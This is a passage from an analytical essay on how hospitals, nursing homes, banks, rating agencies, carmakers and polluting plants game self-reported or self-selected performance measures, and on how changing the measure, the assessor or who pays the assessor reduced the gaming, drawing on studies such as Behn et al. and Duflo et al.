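Crowding in the highest tier also hurts the patients who deteriorate fastest. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the median time to a transplant for candidates in that tier between 2010 and 2024 was 26 days, but nearly 14 percent of deaths among them came within a week of listing.

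### Nursing-home stars

A national registry publicly rates transplant centres on deaths among waiting patients, how quickly patients receive transplants, and whether the new organ survives its first year. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that one failed operation can damage a centre's figures more than one success improves them, which gives centres a reason to avoid difficult cases. The registry adjusts its ratings for risk, but perhaps not enough.

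Nursing homes have more control over their ratings because they supply part of the evidence. Since 2008, CMS has rated each American home from one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. A home can influence some of these three parts more easily than others.

State inspectors visit every 9 to 15 months. According to *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores*, critics say homes can predict the visits and fix problems beforehand. The staffing figures come from payroll records. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* explains that CMS used these records for a more detailed staffing measure from 2022. But most of the health measures rely on the home's own assessments of its residents.

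A nursing home's star rating starts from its inspection result, and staffing and health measures can each add or remove one star, according to *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings*. A home with three stars from inspectors can therefore reach five by doing well on both, and it largely reports the data for one of them itself.

If nursing homes' self-reported scores rose while their inspection scores stayed flat, that would not prove the homes were misreporting. Inspection stars depend on a home's rank within its state, so they cannot rise for every home at once, even if every home improves.

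A better check is to compare the reports with another record of the same event. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall, for example, the home is supposed to report the fall, and the hospital that treats the fracture bills Medicare. A bill with no matching report shows that the home left out the fall. Two national studies found substantial underreporting on at least some of the health measures, according to *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. Government reviewers also found large inconsistencies between homes' assessments and medical records, although mostly in small samples.

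Nursing homes can game the measure of antipsychotic drug use by adding a diagnosis. Homes sometimes give these drugs to sedate residents with dementia, so a high rate counts against them. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia because they may need the drugs. A home can therefore improve its rate by recording schizophrenia for a resident who keeps taking the same drugs. A rise in recorded schizophrenia would not prove gaming, since some residents do have the illness, but an auditor should be suspicious of a first diagnosis in old age with no earlier psychiatric history.

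The resident then takes a drug that may be unnecessary and carries a false diagnosis of a serious mental illness. Families who rely on the stars may choose a worse home than they intended, and a home that reports every fall looks more dangerous than one that hides them. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* found that the stars were only weakly associated with emergency visits and hospital admissions that better care might have prevented.

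### Waiting times and ambulances in England

From 2001 the English health service also published star ratings, which covered about 600 organisations by the mid-2000s. A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, carried special weight, and managers who missed them risked being publicly shamed or dismissed. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror".

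The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported to be waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no such ratings, the share of people on the list waiting that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

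Some of this improvement was real. In surveys, the share of emergency patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

To meet the four-hour target, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period the government measured. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

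Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that staff at a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly from one minute to the next, but these records had a spike at eight minutes, much like the spike in German birth weights just below a payment threshold.

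The target applied only to calls in the life-threatening category, so a service's performance depended on how it classified calls as well as how quickly it responded. The share of emergency calls put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services. Local differences in illness could hardly explain so wide a range, but vague definitions could, without any intent to deceive. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been labelled life-threatening. There were also strong allegations that services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes, to the detriment of rural patients.

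In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The misreporting they found is too little to explain England's lead over the rest of the United Kingdom, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious observer might see the lack of systematic audit as deliberate, since ministers had little to gain from discrediting their own success.

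The worst documented harm occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an organisation rewards only the work it measures. An audit of the hospital's waiting times for new patients would not have revealed the harm to follow-up patients.

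## What happens when firms classify their own risk or pay the classifier?

Hospitals and transplant centres gain when their patients look sicker, whereas a bank gains when its loans look safer, because regulators make it fund risky loans with more of its shareholders' money. The bank also knows its borrowers far better than the regulator does. Bond issuers choose and pay the agency that grades their bonds. Carmakers know years in advance what the official test they must pass will involve.

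### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Deposit insurance and bailouts shift some of a bank's losses to other people. Banks therefore tend to hold less capital than is good for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum.

Under the international Basel agreement of 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however sound the company was. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but required no extra capital. A second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk models once a supervisor had approved them. The main input to the capital formula is the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it fails to pay within the next year. At a probability of 0.38 percent,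 a bank needs €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, and at 0.54 percent it needs €6.09. Required capital rises continuously with this probability, but most steeply for the safest borrowers, so slightly understating the probability saves the most capital on loans to them.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the models against actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. The banks reported default probabilities for both approved and unapproved portfolios, but the estimates affected their capital only where the supervisor had approved the model. The unapproved portfolios therefore show how the same banks estimated risk when the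 estimates did not affect their capital.

In the approved portfolios, defaults exceeded the banks' estimates every year from 2008 to 2012. The estimates averaged 1.8 percent, while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the loans defaulted each year. In the portfolios still under the standard approach, the estimates averaged 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent of the loans defaulted each year. If an unexpected recession explained the gap in the approved portfolios, the estimates should have been too low in both groups.

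Differences between borrowers do not explain the result either. Some companies had a loan in an approved portfolio at one bank and a loan under the standard approach at another. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank where the estimate determined the capital requirement. Both banks were supposed to be estimating the same thing, because the probability of default does not depend on collateral or other loan terms.

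Supervisors had approved the better models first, and those models distinguished somewhat better between companies that later defaulted and those that did not. So a model could rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of nearly all of them. The banks also charged more interest on loans in the approved portfolios, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent, which suggests that they knew these loans were not safer. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults, because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

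They also sorted the loans in the approved portfolios into quartiles by reported probability of default, and calculated how much capital each quartile would have needed if the banks had reported the actual default rates.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 unsecured, as reported | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
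|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, an increase of 76 percent over what they held against these loans. Of this, €24.4 billion was for the safest-looking group.

Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, which fits their incentive. Even without gaming, random error would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts many of the estimates that are too low by chance into the bottom group. But random error would also make the estimates in the top group too high, and here the estimates were too low in all four groups.

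Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year, which is consistent with trying to meet the minimum capital requirement. Banks also understated default probabilities more under the more advanced version of the rules, in which they estimate how much they would lose in a default as well as how likely a default is. Larger banks understated default probabilities less than smaller ones. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had easier ways to save capital.

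The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the model-based approach. But in the approved portfolios, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Supervisors have to approve changes to a model, but some inputs are matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer who doubts the management can leave those doubts out, and the approved model will then produce an estimate that is too low. Behn and colleagues say explicitly that their findings are not about outright fraud.

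A supervisor would struggle to catch this. Many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the loan officer may never have written down the omitted doubt. The results were weaker for the few borrowers with a published credit rating, which a supervisor can compare with the bank's estimate.

As with hospitals, firms that did not or could not game the classification lost ground to those that did. The model-based approach was too expensive for small banks, and the large banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that did not. Some of that growth may have helped the economy, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh it against the loss of safety.

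### When several banks assess the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the reports of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, measuring how far each bank's estimates were from the median estimate for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it.

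Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with risk estimates 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by about one percentage point. Lowering a typical estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent cuts a bank's capital requirement by about a sixth.

A bank with little capital may be less cautious and sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time. They found that a bank's estimates were lower when its capital ratio was lower. At weakly capitalised banks, the reported probabilities also explained less of the variation in the interest rates that banks set when they arranged loans, so these banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reports. The link with capital was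 weaker for listed companies, about which more is publicly known.

On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median is a weak benchmark, and it cannot show which estimate was right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already wanted models that would give favourable results later. That is plausible, but their incentive was less immediate than in Germany.

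The two studies also disagree about where the understatement is largest. Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a stronger effect on estimates for risky borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated risk most for safe ones. Both teams explain their results with the same curved formula. Behn and colleagues say that a given reduction in the estimate saves more capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos say that a risky loan needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. Because the formula can explain both results, they are only a weak test of the theory. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Plosser and Santos measured understatement in percentage points, and a 20 percent understatement is many more points on a risky loan than on a safe one.

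Banks can rate the same loan differently without gaming the rules. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks differed widely on the same loans, but only a few were systematically higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace disagreement to differences in credit models, access to private information, and incentives. The stronger evidence of gaming is that the errors favour the bank, and more so at banks that need the capital. The economist Mariathasan reports this pattern in several countries. Reported risk fell after banks adopted their own models, particularly where banks were weakly capitalised, where the law gave supervisors little power, and where supervisors had many such banks to oversee.

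Supervisors have since found many faults in the models. The European Central Bank inspected the models of 65 large banks over several years and reported more than 5,000 findings (ECB, 2021). Its corrections raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the inspected models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At a basic capital requirement of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, that means roughly €22 billion more capital. Not all of the increase can be attributed to gaming, because the findings include ordinary mistakes and a supervisor has more reason to look for missing capital than for an excess.

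American rules limit the reward for optimistic models differently. The largest banks must calculate their capital requirement with both their own models and standard weights, then meet the stricter result (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, 2026). A more optimistic model therefore saves a bank no capital once the standard calculation is the stricter one. In March 2026, American regulators proposed dropping the model-based calculation for these banks (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). In Europe the models remain, though *Advanced IRB Models Become More Standardized* (Folpmers, 2026) describes a European Banking Authority proposal to simplify them.

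### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Regulators can also deal with a bank's private knowledge by letting an outsider judge the borrower. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, running from AAA (the best) through AA, A and BBB to lower grades. Under the standard approach of the second Basel agreement, a bank lending €100 to a company needs €1.60 of capital if the company is rated AA− or better, €4 if it is rated in the A range and €8 if it is rated BBB. The bank needs €12 if the rating is below BB−, but only €8 if the company has no rating, so a very weak company is better off with no rating than with an accurate one.

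Rules like these create demand for the label itself. A bank that doubts an AAA rating can still hold less capital against the bond, so the rating is worth money even to a buyer who learns nothing from it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank needed $4 of capital for each $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for each $100 of AAA securities backed by similar mortgages. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that such low requirements drew banks into mortgage securities and so helped make these securities a danger to the whole financial system.

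The seller of a bond, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. It can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is independently as likely to rate a bond one step too high as one step too low. With two agencies to choose from, at least one rating is too high three times out of four, and the published rating is on average half a step too high. With three agencies, it is three-quarters of a step too high. If the bond is so complicated that the agencies err by three steps instead of one, the inflation triples. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) makes this argument.

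Payment by the issuer can also influence the agency directly. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds a few years before Standard & Poor's did in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared bonds that both agencies had rated. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the comparison is stronger evidence that payment affects ratings than a rise in Standard & Poor's ratings alone would be, although it covers only one agency's switch.

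The worst failures were in structured products, which pool many loans and divide the income into slices. The top slice is paid first and can be rated AAA even if the loans are risky. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Honest error could explain many of these downgrades, because the agencies' models did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices.

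But error does not explain everything. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A leading agency often let the AAA slice be larger than its own model allowed. It made the largest additions to CDOs for which the model had allowed the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. If the analysts had been using good information that the model lacked, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others. The evidence that issuers shopped for favorable ratings is more mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most generous agency. They call this suggestive, since issuers may have had other reasons to use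 a single agency.

Rating agencies reply that their reputation is all they have to sell, and that no single fee is worth losing it. Some evidence from ordinary corporate bonds supports this. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) measured how far bond prices had moved before each downgrade to test whether agencies were slower to downgrade the issuers that mattered most to their income. They found no sign of such a delay and concluded that reputation was the stronger motive.

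Reputation is a weaker check on rating agencies when a few products bring in much of their revenue. In *Rating the Raters* (2009), Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet show in a model that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Structured products brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Investors also needed years to discover that a rating was wrong, and by then the agency had collected its fees.

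Two studies of competition among credit rating agencies disagree about whether it lowers standards, but they offer little evidence that it raises them while issuers choose the agency. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which a third agency, Fitch, gained market share at different rates. Where Fitch grew more, the ratings of the two established agencies rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when rivals will take much of its future business anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes the result and attributes the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings to differences between industries.

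### Cars built for the test

Carmakers could predict the emissions test, even though they could not choose a more lenient limit. In Europe, the laboratory test used until 2017 lasted about 20 minutes and followed the same sequence of speeds every time. Volkswagen's software depended on that kind of predictability. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software in Volkswagen's American diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could not easily read the software. The fraud began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University used equipment in the cars to measure emissions on ordinary roads.

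Carmakers also lowered their official carbon dioxide figures without any such software. European rules limit a manufacturer's average emissions, and several countries taxed cars by emission band, so a car one gram below a threshold could cost its owner less in tax than a car one gram above it. The old test left many details open, so manufacturers could test a car at a favourable temperature, with a full battery and low-resistance tyres. They could then declare a figure up to 4 percent lower than the one they had measured.

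The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, compared official figures with the fuel that more than a million cars used in everyday driving. Its series *From Laboratory to Road* found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by less than 10 percent for new cars in 2001 and by about 40 percent in the mid-2010s.

A gap alone doesn't prove gaming, because people drive faster than in the test and use air conditioning, which the test left out. But drivers' habits did not change enough to quadruple the gap in fifteen years. Some of the growth came from technology that does especially well in the test, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. These systems do save fuel, but they save more in a test with many stops than on a motorway. It is hard to say whether a manufacturer that fits one to improve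 its test result is gaming the test or complying with it.

This gaming may not have hurt car buyers. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, point out that gaming misleads buyers about fuel costs but also makes cars cheaper to produce. In their simulations, buyers usually gained more from lower prices than they lost from the bad information, even if they believed the official figures. The extra carbon dioxide still harms everyone else.

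## Does changing the measure or the assessor stop the gaming?

A payer or regulator that finds its tiers are being gamed can change the measure, the assessor, or who pays the assessor. Medicare changed the measure for skilled nursing facilities in 2019. Australia stopped letting aged-care homes score their own residents in 2022. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator ran a randomised trial that changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants.

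### Paying for the patient instead of the therapy

A skilled nursing facility provides nursing and rehabilitation, usually after a hospital stay. From 1998, Medicare's daily payment depended largely on how much physical, occupational and speech therapy a patient received. A patient entered a high-paid tier at 500 minutes in seven days and the top tier, which Medicare called "ultrahigh", at 720. A facility that had given 650 minutes could move the patient up a tier by adding 70 more, but was paid nothing extra for going beyond 720. Between 2002 and 2015, the share of days with therapy at or above the 500-minute rate rose from 29 to 82 percent.

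As with the balloon pumps on the heart list, the label could be accurate because the patient did get the therapy, even though the patient may not have needed it.

Rahman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, studied 201,084 Medicare patients who entered a facility with a broken hip from January 2018 onwards. Under the old rules, weekly therapy minutes had sharp spikes just above 500 and around 720. More than half of the patients received just enough therapy to reach the ultrahigh tier.

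In October 2019, Medicare stopped basing payment on minutes of therapy. Its Patient Driven Payment Model bases the daily payment on the patient's illnesses and physical abilities on arrival. The change ended the spikes almost at once, leaving a single hump that peaked between 451 and 500 minutes. Average therapy fell from 97 to 81 minutes a day, mostly at the changeover. The size and speed of the drop suggest that facilities had been giving the extra therapy for the money.

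Patients do not seem to have been harmed in the first months. Rahman and colleagues found no break in the trend in returns to hospital within 40 days, and patients could do about as much for themselves at discharge as before. But the margin of error for returns to hospital runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, so the study cannot rule out modest harm.

*The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes* (2026) is less reassuring. It covers 3.5 million stays up to September 2021 and finds that therapy fell from 122 minutes a day to 96 after the change, then to 88 during the pandemic. It links these reductions to fewer successful returns home and more hospital readmissions.

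That link is hard to interpret. Both outcomes improved slightly just after the change and worsened only during the pandemic, which could have both reduced therapy and harmed patients. Patients who are too ill for therapy also get less of it and do worse. The concern is still reasonable, because the old rules rewarded facilities for giving too much therapy, whereas therapy now costs them money and earns them nothing, which gives them a reason to provide too little.

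### More illness on the record

The new payment depends on a patient assessment that the facility fills in itself, and recorded illnesses increased soon after the change. Among patients with broken hips, the share with recorded shortness of breath rose from 11.2 to 17.7 percent, with stroke from 4.1 to 7.1 percent, and with heart failure from 14.5 to 17.1 percent. An index of medical instability built from such entries rose 22 percent at the changeover. The patients' average age and ability to manage everyday tasks hardly changed.

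The sharp rise in recorded breathlessness between patients who broke a hip in September 2019 and those who broke one in October probably does not reflect a real change in health. But facilities may have overlooked real conditions when payment depended only on therapy minutes. Rahman and colleagues could not separate fuller recording from exaggeration, and suggest comparing the facility's record with that of the hospital the patient had just left. This would be a useful check, although hospitals have their own reasons to record more.

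CMS has since estimated how much recorded severity should have changed between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, given changes in patients, their use of services and longer-running trends. It called the rest of the change "case-mix creep". Medicare's payment has five components with separate severity indexes, and MedPAC (2026) lists the correction CMS calculated for each.

| Payment component | Correction to recorded severity |
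|---|---|
| Speech and language therapy | −15.9% |
| Nursing | −10.6% |
| Drugs and other non-therapy services | −1.9% |
| Physical therapy | +3.3% |
| Occupational therapy | +4.1% |
| All components | −4.3% |

MedPAC attributes the two large corrections to how facilities recorded items such as depression, swallowing difficulties and malnutrition (which also featured in the hospital audits). Median daily costs fell over the same period, which would be surprising if patients were getting sicker. Cheaper therapy explains some of that fall, but not why costs also fell for drugs and other non-therapy services while recorded severity rose.

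The estimates are provisional. The starting year, 2020, included the worst of the pandemic's disruption, and MedPAC wants to see the details of the calculation. It also doubts that the two positive corrections should be made. Recorded need for physical and occupational therapy probably fell because facilities had been giving too much of both, so raising those indexes could restore part of the old excess.

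CMS must also decide whether to correct each component separately. A uniform cut of 4.3 percent would leave more than half of the nursing excess in place and would reduce payments for physical and occupational therapy, where there was no creep. The uniform 5.9 percent cut to private insurers' scores has the same weakness, whereas V28 targeted particular diagnoses.

So far CMS has made neither correction. Its final rule of July 2026 raised payment rates by 2.4 percent, or about $883 million, and left the payment model unchanged, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes payment rules for inpatient psychiatric, skilled nursing facilities*. If 2.4 percent is about $883 million, an excess of 4.3 percent would be worth up to $1.6 billion a year. In its *SNF Final Rule Overview*, LeadingAge considers a correction likely in the rule for 2028 or a later one.

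Medicare had intended the new model to cost the same as the old one. The new model did not end the general overpayment either. MedPAC reports that payments have exceeded the cost of care by at least 10 percent for 25 years, under both models.

The change may still have been worthwhile. Under the old rules, facilities had to put frail patients through extra therapy to raise their income. Under the new rules, they only have to write more on a form, which wastes public money but takes less of the patients' time. Medicare could have expected the new coding because it changed the measure but still let facilities report it themselves.

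### Taking the scoring away from the home

From 2008, Australia's aged care homes also scored their own residents, under the Aged Care Funding Instrument, and the government paid them according to the scores. Claims grew faster than the government had forecast, and in its 2016–17 budget it tightened the scoring and slowed the indexation of payments to save A$1.2 billion over four years.

Some of the growth probably reflected real need. According to Medical Xpress' *New aged care funding model offers reform for Australians* (2020), Kathy Eagar, one of the developers of the replacement system, wrote that the people entering aged care homes had changed substantially since 2008, partly because support programmes let others stay in their own homes for longer. As with American hospitals after simple cases moved to outpatient care, a rising average score did not by itself show that anyone was exaggerating.

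In an impact statement, the Australian Government (2021) said that the incentives in the old instrument could harm the quality of care. It considered keeping the instrument, amending it, or adopting a new classification with independent assessors. It chose the last option, and the Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC) took effect on 1 October 2022.

AN-ACC has 13 classes for permanent residents, based on physical ability, cognition, behaviour and mental health. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How residential aged care funding assessments work*, the assessors work for outside organisations and need at least five years' clinical experience as a nurse, physiotherapist or occupational therapist. Homes do not choose their assessors; the department sends each request to a contractor such as APM (APM, *AN-ACC Assessments*).

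A home would still gain a lot if it could move residents up a few classes, but it no longer scores them itself. At the October 2024 price and weights, the part of the payment that depends on the resident's class ran from about A$54 to A$226 a day across most of the classes.

The department tests the assessors by having two of them score the same resident on the same day without sharing their scores. EY's *AN-ACC Inter-rater Reliability Analysis* (2026), which the department commissioned, covers 1,693 of these double assessments from August and September 2025. The two assessors chose the same class in 87.5 percent of cases. When they differed, the classes tended to be close together. Adjusted for changes in the mix of assessment organisations and states, agreement was 86.3 percent in 2022, fell to 82.7 percent in 2023 and recovered to 87.1 percent by 2025.

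This shows that the result depends little on which assessor visits, but EY notes that it does not show that the class is correct. Both assessors in a pair talk to the same staff and read the same care records, so if a home exaggerates a resident's difficulties, both could assign the same wrong class. They also know that someone will compare their scores, so they may take more care than usual.

Homes can also request a reclassification when a resident's needs change, or a reconsideration when they think the class is wrong. By June 2026, assessors had completed 702,730 assessments, of which 393,204 were reclassifications and 57,784 were reconsiderations, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Residential Aged Care Funding Assessments Dashboard* (2026). Most reclassifications are probably justified, because people in aged care tend to get frailer. But reconsiderations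 rose from about 3 percent of assessments in early 2023 to about 10 percent since late 2024.

Appeals can push the average class up even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that, of every 100 residents, assessors place six a class too high and six a class too low. If the home challenges only the low results and a second assessor corrects them, all the remaining errors favour the home. A bond issuer that picks the highest of several honest ratings benefits in much the same way. The Australian figures do not show how often this happens, and a rise in challenges could also mean that homes had learned to correct real mistakes.

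Advisers still see ways for homes to raise their funding under AN-ACC. HCPA, a consultancy, tells homes that the system changed both how the government calculates funding and how providers "can optimise it". This is marketing, and the advice may amount to keeping better records, but assessors read those records, so better ones could still affect funding.

Independent assessment takes up the time of experienced clinicians who could be treating patients, and assessors completed 14,890 assessments in June 2026. New residents also have to wait, although most have their assessment within 28 days of the home reporting their arrival, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Quality assurance of residential aged care funding assessments* (2024).

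A less obvious drawback of AN-ACC is that it does not record health conditions. Leaving diagnoses out makes the payment harder to game, but they had other uses. Australia's national health statistics agency, AIHW, had used the old instrument to count residents with dementia, and its *Residential aged care* says that the most recent figures are therefore from 2021–22.

It remains uncertain how much exaggeration the independent assessors removed. Australia changed the classification and the assessor on the same day, so even a sharp break in payments would not show which change had caused it. A convincing test would compare an interested party's reports with independent measurements of the same thing, under both the old and the new arrangements, as the Gujarat trial did.

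### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

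In practice, the regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a reform with four parts:

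- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

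Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants audited under the old system. For airborne dust, auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent were above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, as the German birth weights and the English ambulance times did.

| Dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old system | Reform |
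|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The cluster did not appear in the back-checks. It would have if the explanation were innocent, for example if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or the regulator had set the limit at a level that most could barely meet. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors had written down a safe number without measuring anything.

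Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reporting by about 80 percent, but some continued, as the remaining cluster of dust readings shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. This is strong evidence that the incentives had been at fault. Under the old rules, dishonest auditors already risked losing their certificates, but a plant could still refuse to hire an honest one.

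Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit reduced their pollution little because they had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the average reduction is also uncertain, because it depends partly on a few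 extremely dirty plants under the old system. The average reduction shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue persuasively for keeping the parts together, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and one who is checked but depends on plants for work still gains from a reputation for leniency.

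Plants could also avoid scrutiny by not submitting an audit. About 30 percent of those in the trial submitted none in a given year, under either system, and there are signs that the most polluting plants were the least likely to submit one. The trial lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. In every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. Australia's aged-care system now comes close to Gujarat's reform, since the government allocates and pays the assessors, but its double assessments are weaker than Gujarat's surprise back-checks. The reform may be harder to copy where an auditor needs months to understand a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors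 for longer than a year in such cases.

The Gujarat evidence is the strongest of the three because it comes from a randomised comparison with independent measurements of the true values. Medicare's change has clear before-and-after data but no comparison group, and the Australian evidence is more useful for judging whether assessors are consistent than whether homes have stopped exaggerating.

| Repair | What improved | What it cost | What it left open |
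|---|---|---|---|
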